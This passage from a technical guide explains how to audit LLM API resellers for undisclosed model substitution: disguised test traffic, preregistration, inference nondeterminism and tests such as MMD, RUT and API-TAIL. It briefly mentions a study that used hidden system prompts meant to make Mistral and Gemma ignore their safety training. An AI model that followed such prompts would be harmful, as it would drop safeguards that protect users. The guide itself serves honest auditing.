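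Zhao and colleagues collected the WildChat prompts from real people between April 2023 and May 2024, so the prompts are becoming dated. In a sample of the English conversations, 62 percent asked for help with writing and under 7 percent concerned code. By late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming made up more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter, and the average request had grown to over 6,000 tokens. User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens, although that figure excludes the attached history that lengthens modern requests. On open-weight models, roleplay accounted for about 52 percent of tokens and programming for 15 to 20 percent. WildChat is therefore much better suited to testing a reseller that hosts open-weight models than a Claude relay whose customers are mostly programmers.

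For such a relay, an auditor could build requests from the files of a public software project and include a list of tools for the model to use. *AgentProv* (2026) bases its whole test on such requests, comparing which tool a model chooses rather than the words it writes. An auditor could also draw on the newer conversations in *ShareChat* (2025), which contains 142,808 from five chatbot platforms, with an average of 4.62 turns compared with WildChat's 2.54.

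A random sample from WildChat needs some cleaning because the collection includes large families of nearly identical prompts that people sent by script. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how models explain their behavior, grouped prompts with the same first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. An auditor should keep only one per group. Rewording the prompts also helps, since a reseller can download WildChat and look for exact copies. A reseller could still find reworded prompts by searching for similar text, so it is a good idea to have volunteers write some prompts from their own work.

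Before spending anything, the auditor can use another model to check whether the test prompts pass as customer requests, since a reseller could run the same check on its customers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models tell tests from real use by showing them a transcript and asking which it is. It contains 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. An auditor could similarly shuffle the planned prompts among real ones, ask a capable model to find the tests, and drop any planned prompts it identifies.

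### Keeping the auditor honest

Disguising test requests stops the seller from changing its behavior when it is being tested. The auditor also needs blinding and preregistration, which prevent changes to the test that are made to fit the result. If an auditor tries five independent ways of scoring the same answers, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and reports whichever looks worst, the chance of accusing an honest seller is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Zhu and colleagues also considered five scores, but they chose among them by experimenting on models whose identity they knew.

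*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a strict procedure in which the auditor sets the thresholds and the number of requests before sending anything to the suspect endpoint, and so cannot buy another hundred answers because the first batch came close to failing. *API-TAIL* fixed its thresholds, comparisons and list of legitimate configurations before scoring any collected answers. That rules out choosing a threshold to fit the scores, but not looking at the raw answers beforehand.

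The people who prepare and score the answers should not know which provider they came from. Scoring software leaves little to judgment, but someone still has to decide how to handle blank replies, refusals and formatting quirks. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the service left out the space at the start of each answer. A rival test that compares texts character by character flagged the endpoint every time, but only in 21 percent of trials after the researchers restored the space. An auditor who already distrusts a seller may not look for such an error. Auditors can guard against this bias by writing the cleaning rules in advance, replacing provider names with codes, and mixing in answers from a known honest endpoint and a known substitute. If a scorer clears the substitute or flags the honest endpoint, the audit has a fault.

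Preregistration normally means publishing the plan in advance, which would reveal it to the seller. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character of the text. After the audit, the auditor releases the plan, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches.

Auditors should not tell the seller about the test while they are collecting data. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the shadow API operators during their audit or the follow-up, because doing so "could have altered endpoint behavior or availability". They informed the official developers and have been notifying researchers whose papers relied on the resellers. An auditor who intends to name a seller could ask for its explanation after data collection ends, when a change in behavior can no longer affect the results.

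### A plan for 200 requests

Suppose a consumer group suspects that a host selling Qwen3.8-27B sometimes answers with the older Qwen3.6-27B. The group recruits four volunteers in different places, each with their own computer, payment card and account. For five weeks, each volunteer holds two sessions a week, at hours that suit them, with five conversations per session. That makes 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 conversations, each starting with a different prompt. The prompts are reworded WildChat questions and requests from the volunteers' own work, and the volunteers leave the sampling settings at their defaults.

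The group continues 82 of the conversations to look natural, matching WildChat's 41 percent. At WildChat's average length, these conversations add about 308 follow-up requests. Only the first answer in each conversation counts toward the test, because later answers depend on earlier ones and the host may keep a whole conversation on one server.

Before the first session, the group writes down its rule for failing an endpoint. In *API-TAIL*'s long-answer audits of this model, an endpoint failed if more than five of 200 answers were highly atypical of the claimed model. That threshold may shift with a different mix of prompts, so the group repeats the calibration with its own mix and publishes the hash of its plan.

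The model usage is cheap. If each opening prompt has 296 tokens, each follow-up carries 2,000 tokens of text and history, and each answer runs to 400 tokens, the 508 requests use about 675,000 input tokens and 203,000 output tokens. They would cost $2.88 even at the GPT-5 prices that Zhang and colleagues list, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which are much higher than Qwen's. The 200 scored requests alone would cost $0.87, so the cover traffic more than triples the bill. A $10 deposit on each account adds $40, most of it unspent. If preparation and sessions take 20 hours, labor adds $1,000 at the $50 an hour that Zhang and colleagues assume for a researcher's time.

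If *API-TAIL*'s results carry over, the plan has a 98 percent chance of catching the older model at ρ = 0.25, 69 percent at ρ = 0.10 and 19 percent at ρ = 0.05. Doubling the number of scored requests would raise the chance at ρ = 0.10 to 93 percent. These figures are for a copy of the older model hosted by a third party. Long answers almost never exposed the copy on the developer's platform, so the group would need to add short-answer requests to catch it.

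Testing over five weeks also protects against bad timing. If the host uses a substitute model for half its answers in one week and none in the other four, the average ρ is 0.10. A one-week test would miss the substitution four times out of five.

### Costs and limits of disguise

The main drawback of disguising test requests is that the auditor has less control. An auditor who leaves the settings at their defaults has to estimate the host's temperature from the answers. Emissions laboratories had the opposite problem, because their fixed driving schedule gave them control but made tests easy to recognize. Varied prompts and long answers also introduce more legitimate differences between hosts, so the auditor must put more work into calibration.

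Private testers have no legal right to a cover identity, so the plan uses volunteers with real names and accounts. A reseller's terms may forbid one person from holding several accounts, so it is safer for each volunteer to open only one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that buying from shadow APIs may violate the official developers' terms. They kept their volume to what the statistics required and sent their comparison requests to the developers only from authorized regions. *KBF* (2026), another audit of live relays, used a small number of harmless factual questions and did not name the relays.

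A representative sample of customers' prompts would include some that an auditor shouldn't send. Automatic filters flagged about 10 percent of user messages in WildChat as toxic, most of them sexual, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 20. Removing them makes the test requests only slightly easier to spot, because many customers never send such messages.

Volunteers should leave private information out of their prompts, since they cannot know who will read them. OpenRouter warns that each host behind its router has its own rules on keeping prompts, and that some may train on them. Auditors should also never use the same set of prompts twice at one host, because the host could recognize the second audit from its records of the first.

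Every purchase also sends money to a seller who may be using stolen cards or banned accounts. Zhang and colleagues measured over a single period instead of monitoring continuously, partly to avoid supporting the market through "sustained engagement". An audit spread over weeks is harder for the seller to spot and catches intermittent substitution, but the auditor also pays the seller for longer.

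## The trusted reference and honest differences between providers

After collecting the responses to the disguised requests, the auditor has to work out what the claimed model would have answered. Housing testers send a partner to the same agent for comparison, while the auditor uses a reference, a trusted copy of the claimed model. Even an honest seller's answers will differ from the reference, because two hosts running identical weights can produce different text. The auditor therefore has to know how much honest hosts differ before treating a difference as a sign of substitution.

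### Where the reference comes from

When a developer has released a model's weights, the auditor can run them on a trusted machine and generate any number of reference answers under any settings. The auditor can also feed a seller's answer through the model and measure how likely the model was to write each token. However, some models are too large for many auditors to run. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) notes that most users have to reach it through a third party. Compressing the model to fit a smaller machine alters the reference in a way that the audit may be meant to detect.

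For a proprietary model such as Claude, the auditor has to buy reference answers from the developer's endpoint, which limits the available tests.

| Check | Local copy of the weights | Developer's endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two samples of answers | Yes | Yes, at the developer's price |
| Ask questions chosen to identify the model | Yes | Yes |
| Compare log-probabilities | If the seller returns them | Only if seller and developer both return them |
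| Score the seller's text under the claimed model | Yes | No |
| Reproduce other precisions, software and penalties | Yes | Only settings the developer exposes |

The developer's service can also change without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a warning from OpenAI that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. The load balancer fault at Anthropic in August 2025 was one of three faults. InfoQ reported that another disrupted text generation in Claude Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2, and that a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic declared the problems resolved on September 17. An auditor who collected Sonnet 4 answers in late August and tested a relay a month later would have compared the relay with a faulty reference. It is safer to alternate queries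 between the seller and the developer during the same hours, and to check at the end that the developer's answers have not drifted.

The reference must also be the same kind of service as the endpoint being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude to three changes in its programming tool Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. An auditor who had used Claude Code as the reference for a relay's endpoint could have blamed the relay for Anthropic's changes.

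Gao and colleagues also describe using an earlier sample from the endpoint under test as the reference. Comparing old answers with new ones shows whether the endpoint has changed, but a host that has used a substitute from the start would pass.

### Why identical weights write different text

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: a computer works out (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When a model runs, the order of addition depends on the chip, the software, and how many customers' requests the server batches together. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of its response from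 different text.

This happens even at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for a later version of the fix, which is still a large loss of speed for a commercial host.

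An auditor therefore can't rely on answers being identical. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services at temperature 0 and compared the answers with those from their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The outputs never matched exactly. Log-probabilities also shifted between two types of graphics chip and between software versions, so a test based on them has to allow some tolerance. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar instability across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Calculating at 32 bits greatly reduced the instability, but it takes twice the memory of the usual 16 bits.

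Hardware differences may also raise the false alarm rate of statistical tests. Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of graphics card and applied tests designed to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Their rank test flagged the second card in 6 to 9 percent of trials. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of texts are, flagged it in 8 to 14 percent. They counted an endpoint as different only if more than half of the repeated trials flagged it, which leaves a wide margin for hardware effects.

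The software that runs the model, known as an inference engine or backend, can matter more than the chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 such engines and services and tested five engines against a standard implementation. The tests kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same, set the temperature to 0, and sent one request at a time. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 78.5 percent of a set of school math problems correctly on the standard implementation and 61.9 percent on the Ollama engine.

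Ollama's defaults caused much of that gap. It applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which discourages words the model has already used, and it inserted an extra start marker into each prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4. A second engine, LMDeploy, inserted the same marker. With the marker removed, LMDeploy and the three remaining engines scored within a quarter of a point of the standard implementation.

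Other differences were harder to remove. Changing a single optimization, such as the reuse of stored calculations, raised or lowered the DeepSeek model's score on 198 science questions by up to 3.5 points. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared five frameworks on three other models and six benchmarks. They also found that the software alone can change scores significantly at temperature 0, and that the size of the effect depends strongly on the model.

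These defaults can also spoil the auditor's reference. If the trusted copy runs on Ollama with a hidden penalty, honest hosts will seem to be serving the wrong model. Before testing any seller, the auditor should compare the local copy with an endpoint it has good reason to trust, preferably the developer's.

Hosts also choose how to sample from the model's probabilities. Truncation discards unlikely tokens. If the host keeps only the two most likely of the three colors in the earlier example, green disappears and blue rises from 0.6 to 0.67. A presence penalty makes a token less likely once it has appeared in the answer. A penalty of 1.5 divides the token's odds by about 4.5 (*e*¹·⁵), so a second "blue" would have a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.6.

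Default system prompts, the standing instructions that a host adds to every request, can change answers even more. One Qwen host documents that it adds one. *API-TAIL* reports that its test flagged this host in 79 percent of short-answer audits and 99 percent of long-answer ones.

Trivial formatting differences can have just as large an effect. The missing space in the Mistral endpoint's answers strongly affected the MMD test because that test compares texts position by position. One missing character shifts all the text after it, so almost none of the later characters match. The rank test, which scores how likely the words are, flagged the same endpoint in only 19 percent of trials, without any repair to the answers.

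### Testing against many honest configurations

A model can be served correctly in more than one way, so the auditor needs a composite null hypothesis that *some* legitimate way of serving the claimed model produced the answers. To reject it, the auditor has to rule out every legitimate configuration on the list.

Gao and colleagues accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest. They tested each endpoint against both and flagged it only if both tests rejected it, which limits false alarms. Suppose the endpoint really runs 16-bit weights and each test has a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The 16-bit test will reject the endpoint at most 1 percent of the time, so both tests together can't reject it more often than that. The drawback is lower power, because a substitute goes undetected if it passes either test.

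The loss can be severe when the configurations differ a lot. The 100-question color test, with its cutoff of 51 "blue" answers, caught a substitute at ρ = 0.25 in 62 percent of tests. If the auditor must also accept hosts running at temperature 2, where the honest rate of "blue" is 47 percent, the cutoff has to drop to 38 to keep false alarms below 5 percent for those hosts. The test then catches the same substitute about 1 percent of the time. An auditor can avoid much of this loss by first estimating the host's temperature from its answers, as *API-TAIL* does.

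*API-TAIL* shows how to build a larger pool. Its researchers ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. These covered:

- several temperatures and truncation rules, including the defaults published with the model
- a generic system prompt
- weights compressed to 8 and 4 bits
- two presence penalties, two repetition penalties and one combination of both

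They simulated 2,000 honest audits for each configuration and counted the highly atypical answers in each audit. For each configuration, they found the count that only 5 percent of audits exceeded, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold for failing an endpoint. No configuration in the pool therefore fails more than about 5 percent of its honest audits.

A configuration missing from the pool has no such protection. When the researchers removed the five penalty settings, the false-alarm rate for the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer rose to 0.269 in short-answer audits, so an auditor would have wrongly accused the developer more than a quarter of the time. An earlier study by the same team found that this endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. With the penalties back in the pool, the highest rate for any ordinary honest endpoint in those audits was 0.035. Removing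 the penalties caused no comparable rise in the other three combinations of model and request type, so an auditor who checked only those would have missed the problem.

An auditor can find candidates for the pool in the developer's recommended settings, in hosts' documentation, and by probing endpoints to see which settings take effect. The last step is to try the finished test on real hosts. The researchers did this with 26 endpoints. They classed these as honest based on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check that the temperature setting worked, but nobody outside those companies verified which weights they were running.

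### When is it still the same model?

An auditor can't use statistics to decide which configurations belong in the pool. An auditor who includes 4-bit weights treats heavy compression as honest and becomes much less likely to catch it. *API-TAIL* is not entirely consistent on this point. It includes 4-bit weights in its pool but leaves hosts that advertise them out of the group used to judge false alarms.

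Few hosts advertise the 16-bit weights that most developers use and buyers may expect. Of the 37 endpoints listed in *API-TAIL*, four advertised 16-bit weights, 15 advertised 8-bit, eight advertised 4-bit, and ten, including the developer's own, stated no precision.

A host can argue, with good evidence, that 8-bit compression is an ordinary engineering choice whose effects are too small for customers to notice. In benchmarks by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 percent on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 percent at 8 bits, and text classifiers trained to tell compressed models from originals did no better than guessing. None of the tests Zhu and colleagues tried could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. The choice of engine, which hardly anyone calls substitution, sometimes shifted scores more than compression did. Hosts can also argue that exact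 reproduction would slow their service by a third or more, and that developers themselves add penalties and run models on different hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and relies on what it calls "strict equivalence standards" to keep the versions alike.

Buyers can reply that average scores hide losses on particular tasks. In the same benchmark runs, the smaller Llama-3-8B's score on competition mathematics fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent at 8 bits. OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. Gao and colleagues object mainly to secrecy, since users assume that a hosted model is equivalent to the original, and researchers publish benchmark results on that assumption. The host keeps the savings from an undisclosed swap, which Cai and colleagues consider a breach of an implicit contract with the customer.

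A system prompt can turn a service into a different product without changing the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues added hidden instructions designed to make Mistral and Gemma ignore their safety training. No buyer would accept the result as the advertised model, even though the weights were genuine. An instruction to answer in the customer's language is much easier to defend. Whether a prompt is legitimate depends on what it makes the model do and whether the customer knows about it.

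Researchers also disagree about sampling settings. *API-TAIL* tries to ignore changes to them, because a host that changes the temperature is still running the right model. Zhu and colleagues want a test to detect these changes, because a host that lets customers choose a temperature should use the one they chose. The first approach suits an auditor looking for substitution, and the second suits one checking whether the customer gets the service described.

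Disclosure settles many of these disputes. A customer who knowingly buys an 8-bit copy has received the claimed model, and the auditor should then use an 8-bit reference. If a host advertises 8 bits and delivers 4, its description is false. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found that only two of nine providers disclosed optimizations that alter a model's answers. Together.ai mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new question is similar to an old one. Today OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by precision. But a customer who doesn't set the filter may be sent to any available host, and the precision labels in OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* include "unknown".

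Disclosure helps only if the auditor uses it, so an auditor should add any prompt or setting a host documents to the pool before testing that host. The Qwen host that failed up to 99 percent of audits had documented its system prompt, but the pool contained only a generic one. Those failures therefore don't show whether the host was honest.

When a host discloses nothing, the auditor can run two tests and report them separately. The narrow test compares the endpoint with the released weights, run at 16 bits with the developer's recommended settings. The wide test adds compression, penalties and common system prompts to the reference pool. An endpoint that fails only the narrow test probably serves an altered version of the claimed model, and the auditor should say so and ask the host what it changed. The auditor has good grounds to suspect a different model only if the endpoint also fails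 the wide test.

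## Statistical tests on the returned text

The auditor needs a rule for deciding, from a few hundred answers, whether the endpoint serves the claimed model. Three published tests provide one using only the text, without log-probabilities from the seller. Model Equality Testing measures how much the seller's set of answers differs from the reference set. The rank-based uniformity test (RUT) measures how typical each of the seller's answers is of the claimed model. API-TAIL counts only the answers that the claimed model would almost never write. The same endpoint can fail one test and pass another, so the auditor has to know which differences each test detects.

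### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues built Model Equality Testing on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The auditor sends the same prompts several times to both the seller and the reference, then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are, gives each pair a number. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character if the auditor works with characters:

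k(*y*, *y*′) = number of positions *i* at which *y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ.

If both sets come from the same model, an answer should match answers from the other set about as well as it matches answers from its own. The test therefore averages k over three kinds of pairs and calculates

MMD = (average within reference) + (average within seller) − 2 × (average across the two).

Suppose the prompt asks for a short description of a vehicle. The reference returns "a red car" and "a red bus", and the seller's endpoint returns "the red car" and "the blue car". Each word counts as one position. The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the seller's two. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1, so the discrepancy is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

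The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether a discrepancy of 2 is larger than chance is likely to produce. If one model wrote all the answers, it wouldn't matter which ones were labeled "seller". The auditor pools the answers, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the discrepancy each time. The p-value is the share of divisions with a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. The four vehicle answers can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, which give discrepancies of 2, −1 and −1, so the p-value is 1/3 and the auditor has learned almost nothing. With ten answers on each side there are 92,378 divisions, and software tries perhaps 1,000 of them. The auditor flags the endpoint if the p-value is below the chosen false-alarm rate, usually 5 percent.

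Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others. With enough data, it can detect any difference between two models, but two 50-token answers hardly ever match exactly, so a small sample contains almost no matches. The Hamming kernel doesn't have the same guarantee, since two different models could in principle match equally often at every position. The Hamming test still needed the fewest answers of the five tests they compared.

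Their results date from 2024 and concern models now several generations old. With 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against compressed and watermarked copies. That figure assumes the auditor can compare tokens, but commercial endpoints often return only characters, which makes the test weaker. Using characters, the researchers always detected a model from a different family sold as Llama-3.1 8B, and they detected the 70B version in 75 percent of trials. They detected a 4-bit copy every time but an 8-bit copy only 7 percent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

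### Ranking each answer against the claimed model

RUT, the test by Zhu and colleagues, needs only one purchased answer per prompt. It ranks that answer among 100 answers from the auditor's local copy of the claimed model.

The test orders answers by their log-rank score. At each position in an answer, the claimed model can sort its vocabulary from the most likely token to the least likely. A token's rank is its place in that order, and the answer's score is the average of the logarithms of its tokens' ranks. If five tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 20, the logarithms are 0, 0, 1.10, 0 and 3.00, and the score is 0.82. Averaging the ranks themselves would give 5.2, with most of the total coming from one unlikely token. A higher score means that the claimed model generally ranks the answer's tokens as less likely.

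The auditor then converts the seller's score into a percentile among the 100 reference scores for that prompt:

*r* = (number of lower reference scores + *U* × number of ties) / 100,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. If 82 reference answers score lower, four tie and *U* is 0.5, then *r* is 0.84. An endpoint that serves the claimed model under the reference settings is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. Over many prompts its percentiles should spread out evenly.

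The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. The auditor sorts the *n* percentiles from lowest to highest and calculates

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²,

where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th lowest percentile and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where it would lie if the spread were perfect. Suppose an audit of five prompts gives 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

| Position | Even spread | Observed | Squared gap |
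|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.3600 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.2500 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.1225 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.775. Adding 1/60, or about 0.017, gives ω² ≈ 0.79. An honest endpoint scores above about 0.46 in only 5 percent of audits, so this endpoint fails. All five of its answers were less likely under the claimed model than most of that model's own answers. Evenly spaced percentiles would have scored about 0.017, the lowest possible value.

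The statistic also rises if the percentiles bunch near 0 or in the middle. RUT can therefore flag text that is too predictable, such as text written at a lower temperature than the customer requested.

### Counting highly atypical answers

Temperature, penalties and system prompts tend to make all of a host's answers somewhat more or less typical. A host that uses another model for one request in ten leaves 90 percent of its answers unchanged but makes some of the rest very atypical. *API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore corrects for the general shift and then counts the very atypical answers.

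The test measures strangeness by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. In the earlier color example, the model answered blue with probability 0.6, red with 0.3 and green with 0.1. Blue has a surprisal of 0.51, red 1.20 and green 2.30. The average surprisal the model should expect from its own choices, called the entropy *H*, is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90, and the variance σ² is 0.32. The auditor runs the seller's answer through the local copy of the claimed model to get these three numbers at every position *t*, then combines them into one score for the answer:

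*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token that the seller's endpoint actually returned. A score of 0 means that the answer is exactly as surprising as the claimed model's own text should be, and a score of 3 means that it is three standard deviations more surprising.

In an answer made of 25 such color choices, the claimed model would usually choose green two or three times. An answer with seven greens, 12 blues and six reds scores 2.5, while one with nine greens, 11 blues and five reds scores 3.5. The test counts answers that score above 3, so it counts only the second.

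These probabilities depend on temperature, which the auditor may not know. The software tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. It uses one temperature for the whole batch, so it can correct a general shift without making every strange answer look normal. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold set from the pool of legitimate configurations.

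If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, a batch of 200 from an honest host would contain 0.27 such answers on average. The thresholds are far higher: seven for short Qwen answers, eight for short Gemma answers, and five for long answers from either model. They are this high because the test must also pass honest hosts that add penalties or a system prompt, whose effects a single temperature can't fully describe.

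The method used to fit the temperature strongly affects the result. This test gives every answer equal weight, whereas maximum likelihood, the standard method, gives more weight to answers with many uncertain tokens. Switching to maximum likelihood raised the threshold for long Qwen answers from five to ten and reduced power against a 10 percent substitution from 69 to 6 percent.

The fit also removes some of the evidence of substitution. In short-answer audits of Qwen3.8-27B, the average fitted temperature rose from 0.498 for honest traffic to 0.567 when an older release answered one request in ten. If a seller substitutes every answer, the whole batch shifts, and the fit removes general shifts. *API-TAIL* reports power only for ρ up to 0.25, so its results don't establish that the test would catch complete substitution by a closely related model.

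### How often the tests catch a substitute

Zhu and colleagues plot a test's power as ρ varies from 0 to 1 and summarize it by the area under the curve. The area would be close to 1 for a test that always catches any substitution, and 0.05 for a test that flags 5 percent of endpoints at random. The table gives the areas for compressed copies of three small models, based on 100 purchased answers of up to 30 tokens.

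| Substitute | RUT | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

RUT's area of 0.392 for 4-bit Gemma equals that of a test that misses every substitution below ρ = 0.61 and catches every one above it. RUT's real curve rises more gradually, but the comparison shows that it is poor at detecting small amounts of 4-bit compression in this model. The area fell to 0.297 on math problems and 0.136 on programming tasks. For 8-bit Gemma, the area was 0.049, no better than flagging endpoints at random. RUT was much better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety training, with areas between 0.858 and 0.895.

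The researchers also ran another standard test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, on the same log-rank scores. It compared the seller's scores with the reference scores without ranking each answer within its own prompt. Its area for 4-bit Gemma was only 0.017, probably because some prompts draw surprising answers from any model and this variation hid the effect of compression. Since both tests used the same scores, most of RUT's advantage here seems to come from the ranking.

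Cai and colleagues independently evaluated Model Equality Testing on 8-bit copies of Llama models. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent even when the compressed copy answered every request. It did better on the 70B models, but at ρ = 0.20 its power was about 5 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate.

*API-TAIL* covers newer models and different substitutes. The researchers mixed answers from six substitute models, one of them served by two hosts, with answers from a local copy of the claimed model. The table shows how often the test caught substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B in audits of 200 requests.

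| Substitute | Short answers, ρ = 0.05 | Short answers, ρ = 0.10 | Long answers, ρ = 0.05 | Long answers, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 29% | 83% | 69% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (sibling of a different design) | 23% | 73% | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 9% | 33% | 19% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 11% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

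With the Gemma audits included, there are 16 combinations of substitute and request type. At ρ = 0.10, the test's power was at least 69 percent in 13 of them, with a median of 99 percent. The other three all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release. For long answers from the developer's platform, power never exceeded 7 percent, even with 400 requests and ρ = 0.25.

These are good results for low substitution rates, but they come from constructed mixtures in which the genuine answers came from the auditor's own copy of the model under default settings. A real host that substitutes a model may also apply penalties or a system prompt to the answers it serves from the genuine model, which could raise or lower the test's power.

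The researchers also ran RUT and the MMD test on short answers from the same sources. They set each test's threshold so that every configuration in the same legitimate pool would pass. At ρ = 0.10 and 200 requests, both tests had zero power for Qwen and Gemma.

We can't conclude from this that those two tests don't work, because the team adapted them itself for comparison with its own method. It gave the MMD test two answers per prompt, where Gao and colleagues used ten, and slightly changed RUT's scoring and rank formula. A second check was closer to the original MMD test, with ten answers per prompt, 50 tokens per answer and a temperature of 1. It also failed to detect either of two substitutes at rates up to ρ = 0.25, so the adaptation can't be the whole explanation.

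The pool is a more likely cause. RUT and the MMD test are both sensitive to temperature, and having to accept several temperatures reduces their power, as it did in the color test. When the researchers removed the temperature fit from their own test, its power also dropped to zero in three of the four combinations of model and request type. A fairer comparison would correct for temperature before applying any of the three statistics.

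### Why small shares and close relatives are hard to catch

RUT and the MMD test both use the whole set of answers, and the effect they measure shrinks with the square of ρ. If a substitute answers a tenth of the requests, it moves the average of the seller's answers a tenth as far as a complete swap would. MMD is a squared distance, so it falls to a hundredth of its value for a complete swap, as do the squared gaps in RUT. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of requests RUT needs is inversely proportional to the squared distance, so detecting a substitution at ρ = 0.10 takes roughly 100 times as many requests as detecting a complete swap.

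For example, if a substitute's median percentile is 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the claimed model, about 15 requests would catch a complete swap more often than not. For the same chance of detection, the auditor would need about 1,500 requests at ρ = 0.10 and about 6,000 at ρ = 0.05. Even if every one of the substitute's answers ranked above all 100 reference answers, an audit of 100 requests at ρ = 0.10 would produce an average ω² of about 0.51, barely above the 0.46 needed to fail the endpoint.

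Counting extreme answers avoids much of this loss, because the expected number from the substitute falls in proportion to ρ rather than its square. For long Qwen answers, the threshold is five extreme answers. If a third of the substitute's answers score above 3 and none of the claimed model's do, the chance of finding six or more in an audit of 200 requests is about 12 percent at ρ = 0.05, 66 percent at ρ = 0.10 and over 99 percent at ρ = 0.25. These estimates are close to the 19, 69 and 98 percent that *API-TAIL* measured for the older Qwen release on a third-party host.

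More requests help in the same way, as the results for that substitute show.

| Answers | ρ | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.05 | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| Short | 0.10 | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Short | 0.25 | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| Long | 0.05 | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| Long | 0.10 | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Long | 0.25 | 82% | 98% | 100% |

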